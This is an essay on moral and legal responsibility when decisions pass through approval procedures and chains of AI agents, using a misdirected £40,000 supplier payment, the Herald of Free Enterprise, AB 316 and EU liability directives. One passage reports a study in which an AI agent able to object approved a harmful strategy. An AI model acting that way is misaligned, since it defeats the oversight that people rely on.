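Even the weaker principle is doubtful. Mohsen and Naumov acknowledge that Frankfurt constructed counterexamples to it. In a version set in the firm, the administrator knowingly approves a fraudulent payment in return for a share of the money. She does not know that a faulty script would have approved it at midnight if she had refused. She could not have prevented the payment, but that hardly excuses her.

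Under this test, someone can also make harm certain and not be responsible for it. Mohsen and Naumov start with a simpler example, in which three factories take turns and any lake that receives two loads loses its fish. The second factory can make a choice that ensures the fish die whatever the last factory does. It is not responsible, because the last factory could still have killed the fish even if the second had chosen differently.

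An alternative is to hold an agent responsible if its action guaranteed the harm, which Jiang and Naumov call "seeing-to-it" responsibility. Under this definition, the factory that made the fish's death certain is responsible. When the two approvers choose at once, anyone who refuses a genuine invoice is also responsible, because one refusal is enough to block the payment. But if both approve a fraudulent invoice, nobody is responsible, because neither approval was enough by itself.

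Mohsen and Naumov argue that their results on oversight also hold for a standard that makes a person responsible if they either had the power to prevent the harm or guaranteed it. This standard leaves no responsibility gap in the two-approval case. But suppose three people decide by simultaneous majority vote, and all of them vote to pay a fraudulent invoice. None of them could have prevented the payment alone, and none guaranteed it, so the standard holds nobody responsible for a unanimous decision and must be missing something.

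### The NESS test and the avoidance condition

Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, use weaker conditions for responsibility. A person must be capable of acting autonomously, have contributed causally to the outcome, and have had a way to avoid contributing.

To determine causal contribution, they use the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which Porter and colleagues borrowed from legal theory. In the unanimous vote, any two votes were sufficient for payment, and within each pair both were necessary. All three votes were therefore causes, even though changing any one would not have changed the outcome.

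A person meets the avoidance condition if she had an alternative that was less likely to make her a cause of the outcome, even if she could not have prevented the outcome itself. Each of the three voters could have voted against paying, so each is responsible. The administrator who took a share of the money is also responsible, because she could have refused and left the script to approve the payment without her.

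The three standards give quite different results when the two approvers choose at once:

| What they do | Power to prevent | Seeing to it | NESS and avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve a fraudulent invoice | Both | Nobody | Both |
| Only the administrator refuses a genuine invoice | Nobody | The administrator | The administrator |
| Both refuse a genuine invoice | Nobody | Both | Both |

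The last column is by far the closest to how people usually judge such cases. It suggests that the responsibility gap for refused payments came from the demand for a guarantee, and that an approver cannot excuse a careless refusal by saying her colleague might have refused too.

This account still leaves some gaps, which Braham and van Hees call responsibility voids. For example, two friends arrange to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and they go to different ones. Neither is responsible for missing the other, because neither had a choice that was less likely to fail.

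### Being responsible for different parts of the outcome

When a decision has more than two possible outcomes, people can be responsible for different features of the result. Braham and van Hees call this fragmentation and illustrate it with a committee choosing among three job candidates. The same structure can arise at Dana's firm when three people vote on what to do with an invoice from a supplier whose bank details have apparently changed. If they all disagree, the manager's vote decides.

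- The manager votes to pay the new account, which belongs to a stranger.
- The administrator votes to pay the old account, which is the supplier's real one.
- The head of finance votes to hold the payment.

The vote is a tie, so the money goes to the stranger. The administrator helped bring about the tie, and voting to hold the payment would have made her less likely to contribute to money leaving the firm, so she is responsible for the firm paying out. She is not responsible for the supplier going unpaid, because she voted for the option most likely to get the supplier paid. The head of finance is responsible for the supplier going unpaid but not for the firm paying out. Only the manager is responsible for every feature of what happened.

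Braham and van Hees prove that no procedure can have all three of these properties:

- No dictator, meaning that nobody can force whichever outcome she likes.
- No voids, meaning that somebody is responsible for every feature of every outcome.
- No fragmentation, meaning that everyone who is responsible for anything is responsible for the same features.

A group that wants to avoid both dictators and voids must therefore accept some fragmentation. The proof requires at least three possible outcomes, so it does not cover a choice between only paying and refusing. It also shows only that some combination of choices and expectations, possibly a very unlikely one, will cause trouble. Finally, it treats every feature of an outcome as relevant, although Braham and van Hees point out that the proof does not need all of them.

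They think fragmentation is the most acceptable of the three, because a dictator would deprive the group of what its other members know, and voids would let culpable managers escape responsibility. But they also see a problem with fragmentation. If the firm wants its money back from the three voters, somebody has to decide how much worse it is to be responsible for the whole result than for half of it, and each voter has a reason to dispute the answer.

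A person can also be responsible for something she strongly opposed. Braham and van Hees argue that people who voted for Ralph Nader in Florida in 2000 were partly responsible for George W. Bush becoming president, since they could have voted for Al Gore. Most of them were much closer to Gore than to Bush in their views.

Fragmentation looks fairly harmless in the supplier's case. It resembles Thompson's advice to describe outcomes narrowly, and the firm learns more from knowing who favoured paying an unverified account than from finding all three responsible for "the loss".

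### Whether a better vote was available

Braham and van Hees's account depends on the probabilities each voter assigned to the others' votes, which are hard to establish afterwards. *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) offers an alternative without probabilities, which compares the votes a member could have cast. One vote is better than another for avoiding a decision if it avoids that decision in every case where the other does, and in at least one further case. A member is responsible for the decision if a better vote than the one they cast was available. In the unanimous vote to pay a fraudulent invoice, all three members are responsible because each could have cast a better vote by voting against.

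The theorems exclude procedures that require unanimity, so they do not apply to the two approvers. But the definition gives the same answers in their case as the NESS test and the avoidance condition, because approving is always the better way to avoid a refusal and refusing is always the better way to avoid a payment.

Responsibility gaps can still arise when a group votes on several questions and a formula turns the answers into a decision. Suppose three reviewers vote on whether an invoice is higher than last month's and whether the order was larger. The firm pays only if the majority answers to both questions match, since a larger order should mean a higher invoice. All three say that the invoice is higher but the order was not larger, so the firm refuses to pay. If they were wrong about the order, it is unclear who is responsible for the refusal.

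On this definition, nobody is responsible. A reviewer who said that the order was larger would have helped if the others thought the bill was higher, but would have done harm if they thought it was not. The reviewers could not see one another's answers, so none of them had an answer that was better in every case. Duijf and Van De Putte prove that such gaps in responsibility cannot arise if each answer always pushes the decision in the same direction. A firm can check for this condition quite easily when it designs an approval form.

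The definition ignores honesty, so a reviewer can be responsible for a bad decision because she answered truthfully when a false answer would have been more likely to prevent it. This matters for the discursive dilemma, a puzzle about votes on several questions, which philosophers use to argue for holding organisations responsible. It is also a reason not to equate responsibility in this sense with fault.

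### What an approver can see

An approver may have the power to prevent harm without knowing how to use it. Suppose the administrator's screen shows two account numbers for one supplier, and she must pick one. One number comes from the supplier's letter, and the other became garbled on its way through the chain of agents. Choosing the correct number would prevent the loss, but she has no way of knowing which one it is.

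If she picks the wrong number, she is not responsible under the avoidance condition, just as the friends who went to different places were not. If the screen had also shown the letter, she would have known which number to pick and would be responsible for picking the other. Her powers and the log entry would be the same in both cases. What the firm shows an approver therefore affects both whether she is responsible and whether anyone can prove it later.

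Hidden information also changes the two-approval case. If the manager chooses first but the administrator's screen does not show the manager's choice, the administrator is effectively in the same position as if they chose at the same time. She may be the only person who can still get a genuine invoice paid, but she would not know it.

The theorem about elected dictatorships therefore needs adjusting for procedures in which people cannot see everything. Jiang and Naumov report that the procedures without gaps then lie strictly between two classes, the "epistemic" (knowledge-related) and "semi-epistemic" elected dictatorships. Giving someone the final say does not prevent a gap if that person could not have known how to use it.

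As in Thompson's account, careless ignorance is no excuse. An administrator who had the letter on her screen but never opened it would still be responsible.

An early version of Braham and van Hees's theory, in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), requires that a person had a *reasonable* opportunity to do otherwise. A button marked "hold" would give the administrator a sure way to prevent a wrong payment. But if she has no time to check the requests, she would have to hold them all and leave every supplier unpaid. It is doubtful that this counts as a reasonable opportunity.

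False information can excuse everyone at once. Suppose both approvers see "details verified" because the other company's agent reported that it had checked the letter. The agent has been right for two years, but this time it is wrong. Braham and van Hees call this an epistemic void, in which each person has a false but justified belief and so gives no weight to the outcome that occurs. They once argued that such voids are too peculiar to worry about in committees, but they concede that this argument is less convincing elsewhere. The conditions for an epistemic void do not seem peculiar in a chain of agents that pass one another confident summaries.

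That void might disappear if the model included more people. Braham and van Hees cite a puzzle from the philosopher Helen Beebee. If your plant died because a neighbour failed to water it, then it seems the Queen of England's failure to water it was also a cause. Nobody blames the Queen, and a model avoids the problem by leaving her out. But a model can also leave out someone who may be responsible. In a model that covers only the two approvers, nobody is responsible for the wrong payment, but somebody may well be if it also includes whoever decided to display another company's unchecked report as "verified".

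### When the agent that decides is an AI

Suppose the firm adopts an elected dictatorship and gives the payments agent the final say on every invoice. In the formal model there is no gap, because the agent could always have paid or refused and is therefore responsible. But on the standard view an AI agent is not a moral agent, so it cannot bear that responsibility. The people who acted earlier can all say that the agent might have overruled them. Every invoice therefore leaves a gap, although the same rule prevents gaps when a person has the final say.

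Braham and van Hees's theorem does not apply here because it assumes that everyone in the procedure can bear responsibility. A better approach is to keep the AI agent in the tree and ask which *people* had a strategy that would have worked whatever the agent did. If the manager has a day to cancel any payment the agent makes, she could have prevented every wrong payment. If she can also pay invoices the agent refuses, she can decide whether each invoice is paid, which closes the responsibility gap. This works only if she sees enough to know when to step in.

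Jiang and Naumov suggest in a footnote that, for now, responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. One could represent this in the tree by treating the agent's choices as the owner's. But the firm did not choose what the payments agent would do with each invoice, so this would be vicarious responsibility, which suits compensation better than blame.

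The AI agents in Mohsen and Naumov's factories are also "responsible" only in the sense that they had the power to prevent harm. Knowing this is useful when designing a system, but at least one agent has to use that power. Agents built on the same model may misread the same letter in the same way. In the news task that Shen and colleagues studied, an agent that could have objected to a harmful strategy approved it. If two payments agents both approve a fraudulent invoice, the supplier still has nobody to question, even though the procedure has two-oversight.

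## Holding the organisation responsible

The supplier could take its questions to the firm instead. People complain to companies, and courts order companies to pay damages, but philosophers disagree about whether a company itself can be to blame. Collectivists think it can, while individualists think only people can be to blame, so "the firm is at fault" is at best shorthand for a claim about the people who run it.

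### The Herald of Free Enterprise

In March 1987 a car ferry, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, left Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open and capsized, killing almost 200 people. List recounts that an inquiry found very poor safety standards at the operating company, Townsend Thoresen, but that nobody was legally responsible to an extent that seemed to match the harm. Philip Pettit uses the disaster to argue for collectivism.

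Prosecutors charged the company itself with manslaughter, but the trial collapsed in 1990 because they could not prove the guilt of an individual senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind", as English law required. Under a 2007 Act, a British company can be guilty if a gross failure in how it organised its activities causes someone's death and senior managers played a substantial part in that failure. The Act is closer to Pettit's view, though it applies only to deaths.

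List is a collectivist, but he rejects the argument that collectivism must be true because individualism leaves gaps in responsibility and such gaps are bad. It may simply be an unfortunate fact that individual blame sometimes falls short of the harm, and wishful thinking to assume that an organisation must be to blame for the rest.

In a footnote he credits Hein Duijf with a more careful version, which says that if a theory of responsibility produces gaps that seem intolerable, the theory probably needs to change. It could recognise groups as responsible, or it could loosen the conditions for holding individuals responsible. Braham and van Hees loosened the conditions for the two approvers who both refused a genuine invoice, and this closed the gap without having to blame the firm.

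### What makes a group an agent

Collectivists therefore need a separate reason to think that organisations can be responsible. List and Pettit argue that some organisations can be because they are group agents, organised bodies with their own procedures for forming aims and judgements and acting on them. Firms, courts and universities can be group agents, but a crowd cannot. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs are not a group agent either, because although they share a plan, each still decides for herself.

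The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that all talk of a group's beliefs was metaphorical. He held that saying the working class is determined to resist a law only means that most workers are. List thinks Quinton may be right about the working class but not about firms. Economists explain what a firm does by treating it as an agent that pursues profit based on its beliefs about its market. List argues that if the best explanations have to treat firms as agents, we have some reason to think that they really are.

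Some explanations may not need the firm. The earlier explanation of the lost £40,000 worked quite well with only Dana, an administrator, a developer and a manager. But if the svc-finance account had survived two heads of finance and a complete change of administrators, its survival would be easier to explain by the firm's lack of any procedure for reviewing old accounts than by anything one of these people wanted.

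Collins (2018) draws a similar line in *Collective Responsibility Gaps*, using the oil company BP as an example. It would be wrong to treat BP as the cause of an oil spill if one employee had caused it by acting outside her role, but right if BP's oversight procedures more or less ensured that some such disaster would happen. By this test, an administrator who skips the firm's required phone call has caused the loss herself, but if the firm lets five users change any supplier's details with no check, the firm has caused it.

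A group agent must also meet List's conditions for the responsibility of any agent, including the ability to make moral judgements and act on them. Collins notes that an organisation fails this condition if its procedures give members no way to raise moral reasons. Awkwardly, a firm could then escape blame by ignoring every complaint. List proposes that the law should allow organisations to operate in high-stakes settings only if they can show that they meet the conditions. Under this proposal, the ferry company should not have had permission to run ferries if it did not meet them.

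### The discursive dilemma

Pettit and List also argue that a group can reach a judgement that none of its members holds. Suppose a committee of three, instead of the finance manager alone, had decided whether to use the payments agent. The firm's policy is to approve an agent if and only if it reads letters accurately, its account is secure and the firm can reverse its mistakes in time.

| | Reads letters accurately? | Account secure? | Mistakes reversible? | Approve? |
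|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Head of IT | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Internal auditor | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The firm rejects the agent unanimously if it counts the votes in the last column. But if it takes a majority vote on each of the three questions and then applies its policy, it approves the agent, although every member thinks it shouldn't. This conflict is called the discursive dilemma. List describes a court with the same pattern of votes, which finds a defendant liable for breach of contract although no judge believes he is.

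The problem also arises with more members and more questions. A group that follows the majority on each of several connected questions will sometimes contradict itself. To stay consistent, it must sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject. List concludes that there is no general way to divide a group's responsibility among its members.

That conclusion depends on an assumption about what makes a member responsible. If only people who voted for the final decision are responsible, nobody on the committee is. But in this example the finance manager and the auditor both said that the account was secure, although five users were sharing it. If either had said no, the firm would have rejected the agent. If they answered without checking, they were careless, and the fact that each would have rejected the agent for some other reason hardly excuses them.

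### Whether individualism leaves a deficit

The case is harder when all three members checked properly and had good grounds for their answers. Pettit thinks that if we refuse to blame the committee, there is a "deficit in the accounting books". Szigeti (2014), in *Are Individualist Accounts of Collective Responsibility Morally Deficient?*, denies this. On Szigeti's view, if the harm came from somebody's culpable wrongdoing, that person is responsible, and if it did not, nobody is, including the group.

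Szigeti discusses a university committee that votes in the same pattern on whether to give a lecturer a permanent post. If the committee counts the votes on each requirement, she gets the post, and a rival can complain that no member wanted her to have it. If the committee counts the members' final verdicts, she is refused, and she can complain that, on each requirement, a majority found in her favour. No procedure avoids both complaints, and Szigeti argues that it makes little sense to blame the committee when every option open to it was equally objectionable.

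This is persuasive for the lecturer but less so for the payments agent. Rejecting a good agent loses the firm some time, while approving a bad one may cost it £40,000. The firm would therefore have done better to count the final verdicts or to require unanimity on every safety question. Szigeti argues that whoever adopted the voting rule is not to blame, because they had no better rule available, but in this case they did. That helps individualism, because there is then a person to blame for the choice of rule.

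Pettit also worries that if groups are never responsible, people will have an incentive to form them in order to do harm without blame. Szigeti replies that anyone who did this deliberately would be individually culpable. His reply does not cover a firm that, without anyone planning to avoid blame, ends up with agents from several companies because each was the cheapest at the time. Nobody has much reason to fix that arrangement.

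An individualist can support making the firm pay, because that would give it a reason to prevent harm. Szigeti accepts that people can owe redress for harm they are not to blame for, often because of their role in an institution. The lecturer, for instance, might deserve another chance the following year because her career had depended on a method of counting. A supplier who wants her money has little reason to care whether the firm pays because it is to blame or because it ought to put things right.

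It matters more for the families of people who died on the ferry, who may have wanted somebody to condemn. But unlike in the voting puzzle, better options were plainly available. Captains had asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the bow doors were closed, and managers had dismissed the request. List only supposes, for the sake of argument, that no individual did wrong. In the real case, there may have been culpable managers whom the law failed to reach.

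### Whether blaming the firm excuses its members

In List's theory, the finance manager remains responsible for her part even if Dana's firm accepts that "the organisation failed". List holds individuals responsible for the parts they knowingly and voluntarily play in what a group does, whether they act for it, authorise its actions or design its procedures. The manager acted for the firm when she approved the payments agent. The board authorised the project when it demanded working agents by the end of the quarter. Whoever let each department approve its own agents designed the procedure. In List's view, their shares of responsibility need not add up to the firm's.

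He also compares the members of a group to the parts of a body. We attribute a person's action to her and not to her muscles, although she could not act without them. The comparison supports his claim that the firm's actions are its own, but it is a poor guide to blame because the firm's members, unlike muscles, can refuse to share a password.

As Thompson objected, fining only the organisation leaves its individual members to bear the cost. It can also protect directors, who can agree to a settlement and pay it with the company's money without anyone asking what they did. Collectivism does not require fining only the organisation, since it allows both the firm and its directors to be to blame.

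Szigeti adds that calling companies persons can increase their power. In *Citizens United* (2010), the US Supreme Court allowed corporations to spend money on political advertising, partly by treating their interests like those of people. List thinks companies can be responsible without having rights for their own sake. He argues that they have no conscious experiences, so any rights they have must serve people. Szigeti asks why collectivists, if they can treat companies and people differently over rights, shouldn't do the same over responsibility. List can reply that, on his view, rights for one's own sake depend on being able to have experiences, while responsibility depends on judgement and control.

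### When several companies form no group agent

The tasks in Dana's chain passed through agents from more than one company. Suppose a third company, a software vendor, built the firm's assistant agent and its payments agent. The firm, the correspondence company and the vendor are each group agents, but it doesn't follow that the three together form a group agent.

Collins distinguishes three kinds of collective. An agential collective, such as BP, has a procedure for making decisions as a group. A teleological collective, such as the companies that lobby for fossil fuels, has no such procedure, but its members work towards a common goal and respond to one another. A diffuse collective, such as all the companies and people who use plastic, has neither.

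At most, the three companies share the aim of clearing the supplier queries, which would make them a teleological collective. Collins imagines two environmental organisations cleaning up plastic in the Pacific, one of which starts in the east because the other has started in the west. Any "joint decision" by the two organisations is only their separate decisions joined by "and". A company's board, by contrast, can settle on a compromise that no director would have chosen. The three companies had no meeting at which they could have decided, as one body, to check the supplier's new bank details.

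Collins thinks even diffuse collectives can cause harm. Her main example is the Great Pacific Garbage Patch, a vast area of floating plastic. If Coca-Cola had not made the bottles that ended up there, another company's bottles might have taken their place. The patch exists because a large number of companies and people use plastic, whoever they are. Collins borrows an analogy from List and Peter Menzies about a pigeon trained to peck at red things. The pigeon pecks at a crimson card because the card is red, and the exact shade is irrelevant.

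The £40,000 case differs from the plastic case because each company's part probably did make a difference. If the correspondence company's agent had read the letter correctly, or if the firm had telephoned the supplier, the money would have gone to the right account. Collins's analysis would fit better if thousands of firms let one another's agents change records without checks and suppliers somewhere lost money every week, because the losses would continue even if any one firm stopped doing this.

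In Collins's view, a diffuse collective cannot be to blame because it has no will of its own, and a teleological collective probably cannot be either. She would instead blame each member of a harmful lobby for making itself part of a group that does harm. Dana's firm might similarly be to blame for joining a chain without asking how the other companies check instructions, even if the copying error was entirely those companies' own.

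Duties to prevent the next loss are also hard to assign. The firm cannot inspect the correspondence company's agent, which Collins would call an ability gap. The vendor could add a warning to every agent it sells, but it may be unclear why it must take on that work for chains it knows nothing about, which would be a justification gap. The companies could create a joint body with power over all their agents, and it might be a group agent with duties of its own. But Collins points out that international organisations can do only what their member states let them do, and a joint body would be limited by its member companies in the same way.

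### Employers' liability and software agents

A court can make a company pay without settling whether the company is an agent in List's sense, because the law already treats companies as persons. The firm owes the supplier £40,000 for goods, and paying a stranger does not normally cancel that debt. So the firm bears the loss first and then looks for someone to share it.

Employers' liability, the legal form of vicarious responsibility, is the best-established way to hold a company responsible for someone else's conduct. It applies only if the employee's wrong is closely connected with their job. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an auditor who had leaked the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues over a grudge, although his job had given him access to the data.

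In a legal statement published on 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on English law and technology, considered whether this extends to software agents. According to Freshfields, a law firm, the taskforce concluded that English law can generally deal with harm from AI without a wholly new regime. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that the statement is not law, but that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on other subjects.

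An employer is not vicariously liable for the actions of an AI agent. Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* that vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong, and an AI system is not a legal person. The firm can still be liable for an employee who supervises an agent carelessly, or for its own negligence in running the agent on a shared account without checks.

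Victims can therefore be worse off when a firm replaces a clerk with an AI agent. If a clerk's careless typing causes a third party a loss that the law recognises, the firm is liable even if it trained her well. But if a well-tested agent makes the same mistake, the victim has to find a person or company that was careless.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability*, the final statement also covers two doctrines that might help. The first is non-delegable duties, which a person or organisation still owes after giving the work to someone else. A hospital can owe such a duty to its patients, but a manufacturer is unlikely to owe one to a supplier over an invoice. The second is the "material contribution" approach to causation. Under it, a claimant can sometimes succeed by showing that the defendant's fault contributed more than negligibly to the harm, without proving that the harm would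 not have happened otherwise. This approach could suit a case in which several agents in a chain each made an instruction slightly worse.

The company that trained the underlying language model usually cannot be held responsible. Legal IT Insider reports the taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain.

### California's AB 316

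Companies have already tried to shift responsibility to their AI systems. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could pay full fare and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its rules required him to apply before the flight. It argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02.

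California law prevents a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the harm (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026). The law has applied since 1 January 2026, as EPIC, a privacy group, records. In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), its analysis of the bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee cites the Air Canada case. The committee knew of no defendant who had won with such an argument.

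TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They feared that courts would read it as excluding all evidence about an AI system, even evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, or the fault of others. The California Legislature's *AB 316* describes amendments of 2 September 2025 that clarified the point. The final text lets defendants present all of this evidence, and the plaintiff must still prove every part of her case.

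The law therefore has a limited effect. It would stop the vendor from arguing that the payments agent had acted on its own, but the vendor could still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do with a garbled instruction. That argument is nearly the same, and it is close to Matthias's reason for thinking that makers of learning machines lack control. Courts will have to decide how to distinguish the permitted defence from the forbidden one.

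### The two European directives

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, later withdrawn, that would have reduced the evidence claimants needed in AI cases. Courts could have asked AI providers for evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*.

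The Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal on 11 February 2025. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) quotes the Commission's reason, that there was "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) dates the official notice of withdrawal to 6 October 2025.

A presumption of causation could have helped a firm whose only evidence was one line about svc-finance. The power to obtain evidence would probably have helped less, because the proposal limited it to "high-risk" AI systems. An agent that edits supplier records would probably not have counted as high-risk.

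The revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, is still in place, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products that go on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was not negligent. Courts can order manufacturers to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume that a product was defective.

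But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, lost personal data or damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work. Even if the firm were in the EU, the directive would not cover its £40,000 loss. If a similar chain of agents garbled a hospital's order for medicine and a patient was harmed as a result, the patient might have a claim.

She might also be able to claim against the maker of a defective component. The directive allows this only if the component was built into the product, or connected to it, within the control of the product's manufacturer. An outside agent that a product finds and contacts while running may not meet that condition.

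### Three companies and one loss

Suppose Dana's firm sues the correspondence company and the vendor. The correspondence company says its agent only requested a change, and that the firm's own agent made it. The vendor says its agent followed an instruction, and that the firm chose to run it on svc-finance. Both say the firm should have telephoned the supplier.

AB 316 would not prevent any of these replies, because each is about what another company did, and the law only stops companies from blaming the AI. Srinivasan, writing on the blog of the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, objects that when three companies' systems interact, the law does not specify which company loses the defence. The text seems clearer than that, since it applies to every defendant who developed, modified or used the AI system. It is unclear, though, whether Dana's firm "used" the correspondence company's agent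 by hiring that company and letting its own assistant agent pass on a task.

Srinivasan's stronger point is that employers' liability and American product law on component parts don't fit well when one agent picks another while it is running. Employers' liability assumes that somebody authorised the agent to act, and the law on component parts assumes that a manufacturer knows what it is putting together. Dana's firm had at least hired the correspondence company. If her assistant agent had instead found a stranger's agent in an online directory, it would be much harder to identify anyone who had chosen the chain.

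The companies' contracts may settle who pays. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* observes that when there is no contract, negligence often decides this. But English courts seldom award damages in negligence for purely financial loss unless the defendant had taken on responsibility for it. The correspondence company and the vendor may have no contract with each other, in which case each would have to rely on its contract with the firm.

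Suppose a court nevertheless finds all three at fault and puts half the blame on the firm, 30% on the correspondence company and 20% on the vendor. The firm bears £20,000 and can recover £12,000 from the correspondence company and £8,000 from the vendor. If the vendor has gone bankrupt, the result depends on the rule for sharing liability. Where each defendant pays only its own share, the firm loses another £8,000. Under joint and several liability, the firm can collect the full £20,000 from the correspondence company, which is left with a worthless claim against the vendor.

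Srinivasan suggests that legislators choose between these rules or adopt a third, under which courts would presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible unless it can show otherwise. Here that would be the vendor, which built the assistant agent that passed on Dana's task. But the firm chose the correspondence company. The vendor could try to rebut the presumption by showing that its assistant passed on Dana's request accurately, but it would need the messages between the agents, which nobody kept.

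## How bureaucracies tie acts to offices and persons

Government departments faced a similar difficulty when they worked on paper. A tax demand comes from an office rather than from the clerk who calculated it, and it stays valid if she leaves the next day. Identifying the people behind it requires a file that shows who handled it.

### Weber on offices and files

The sociologist Max Weber gave the best-known account of how bureaucracies work in *Bureaucracy* (1921). Each office has fixed duties and limited powers to carry them out. Higher offices supervise lower ones, and people affected by a decision can appeal to the office above. Officials work from written files and preserve them in original or draft form. They keep official money apart from their own. When an official leaves, a successor takes over the post.

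An official therefore acts under an impersonal identity. Weber says that a feudal vassal owed loyalty to a particular lord, whereas an official owes it to "impersonal and functional purposes". Someone applying for a building permit should get the same answer whichever official is on duty.

The account svc-finance looks a little like an office, since it has its own powers and can outlast the people who use it. But an office normally has one holder at a time, so if the head of payments signed an order on 3 November, staff records will show who that was. Five users held svc-finance at once, so the account name alone doesn't identify which of them acted. Service accounts also lack the duties that the powers of Weber's offices exist to serve.

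Weber adds that permanent offices are historically the exception. Most rulers gave important business to companions or court servants, whose authority was temporary and loosely defined. When Dana asks her assistant agent to clear a backlog, the authority she gives it is closer to theirs than to that of a permanent office.

This describes what Weber called a pure type, but real departments lose files and leave duties unclear. According to *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021), Weber's readers, not Weber himself, turned his model into a synonym for traditional bureaucracy.

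### Rule by nobody

The political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969), in *Reflections on Violence*, was much less confident that anyone could identify the person responsible for an official act. She called bureaucracy "the rule by Nobody" because neither one person nor many can be held responsible in it. She argued that if tyranny is government that does not have to account for itself, bureaucracy is the most tyrannical form of all, since there is nobody left to ask for an account. At the end of the essay, published in The New York Review of Books, she adds that people in a fully developed bureaucracy have nobody to argue with or bring their grievances to, which she thought helped explain the student revolts of the 1960s.

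Arendt worried about citizens losing political power. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Bureaucratic Danger in Academia* (2022) describes her fear that university-educated experts would replace republican self-government. The supplier who rings Dana's firm about her unpaid £40,000 invoice may have much the same experience on a far smaller scale.

Weber's model includes a remedy that Arendt leaves out here, the right to appeal to a higher office. The official who hears the appeal may never learn which clerk made the original decision, but the citizen has somebody to argue with. So "rule by Nobody" seems a better description of bureaucracies where appeals have stopped working than of bureaucracy in general.

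### Davies on accountability sinks

In an interview for Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), Dan Davies, a writer and former banking regulator, described an "accountability sink" as an arrangement that produces a decision with "no identifiable human being as its owner". He had set out to write a book about managers who dodge responsibility, but after about a year he concluded that a modern economy cannot run if individuals take every decision and answer for it personally. Sometimes people want a decision to be impersonal. A judge, for instance, should follow the written law and not her own preferences.

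Davies objects to the loss of feedback. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes his view that a sink breaks a link, so that the people a decision affects cannot influence the system that made it. It gives the example of a hotel executive who cuts the cleaning staff to save money. A guest arrives and her room isn't ready. The desk clerk can offer her a voucher but has no way to tell the executive what the cut has done.

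Dana is in the clerk's position when the supplier rings. She can apologise, but she can't change how the payments agent works and may not know who can. If ten suppliers had complained in October, the finance manager who approved the agent might not have heard about any of them. Putting a name in the log would help an investigator in November, but it would not have brought those complaints to the manager's attention.

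Davies also proposes a "fundamental law" that people can be accountable for a decision exactly as far as they are able to change it. This explains why shouting at Dana is unfair and useless. Taken literally, the law is too strong. Once the money has gone, the manager can't get it back either, but the auditors can still ask why she approved the agent. The law works better if it refers to the power a person had when they made the decision.

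In *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, Davies discusses an example from Mark Bovens and Paul 't Hart, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. One can blame the contractor that set aside warnings about rubber seals in cold weather, or the poor communication between the contractor and NASA. One can also blame NASA's shift towards launching unless somebody proved it was dangerous, or the competition for funds that encouraged a busy launch schedule. Davies thinks all four explanations can be true together, so there may be no answer to the question of who is *really* to blame. In Davies's view, the choice among them often depends on whom the investigator wants to blame.

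That seems right about a single culprit. But the contractor and NASA's managers could each still be asked about their own part, and somebody has to decide whom to call.

### Bovens's four models

Bovens treats that as a practical choice. His book *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998) sets out four models of who answers for an organisation, and his *Public Accountability* (2005) restates them. The difficulty, he says, is that officials inherit practices they did not start and leave before their own decisions take effect, so an organisation's conduct often comes from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

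| Model | Who answers | Attraction | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate | The organisation itself | Nobody has to find the individuals | Penalties can come too late or hit innocent people, and the organisation may not learn from them |
| Hierarchical | The person at the top, for everyone | Outsiders know at once whom to ask | Information reaches the top late or incomplete |
| Collective | Any member, for the whole | It is quick | It ignores how much each member did |
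| Individual | Each person, for her own part | It fits the facts of the case | Superiors and colleagues may press people to go along |

The hierarchical model works less well in practice than in theory. Bovens reports that parliaments in Britain, Australia and the Netherlands have tended to hold ministers to account only for matters they knew about and could influence. The problem grows when a government hands a service to an independent agency, because the minister still formally answers for the service but knows little of its daily work. Some parliaments have therefore begun to question the heads of agencies directly. Dana's firm similarly handed its supplier correspondence to another company. The firm's head of finance can answer for hiring that company, but only the company's managers can explain how its agent reads letters.

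Bovens objects to the collective model for much the same reason as Thompson. In a fraud at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, the model would have treated a statistician who only processed data like a director who ordered secret bank accounts. He thinks the model suits small bodies whose members decide things together. A shared account tends to impose the model on people who do not decide things together. The two administrators on svc-finance come under suspicion for everything done through the account, although they never agreed on any of it.

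The individual model is the fairest but also the most demanding. It requires evidence of what each person did. People also need a real chance to refuse, which is why Bovens wants protected ways for them to report wrongdoing.

### Signatures, initials and accounting officers

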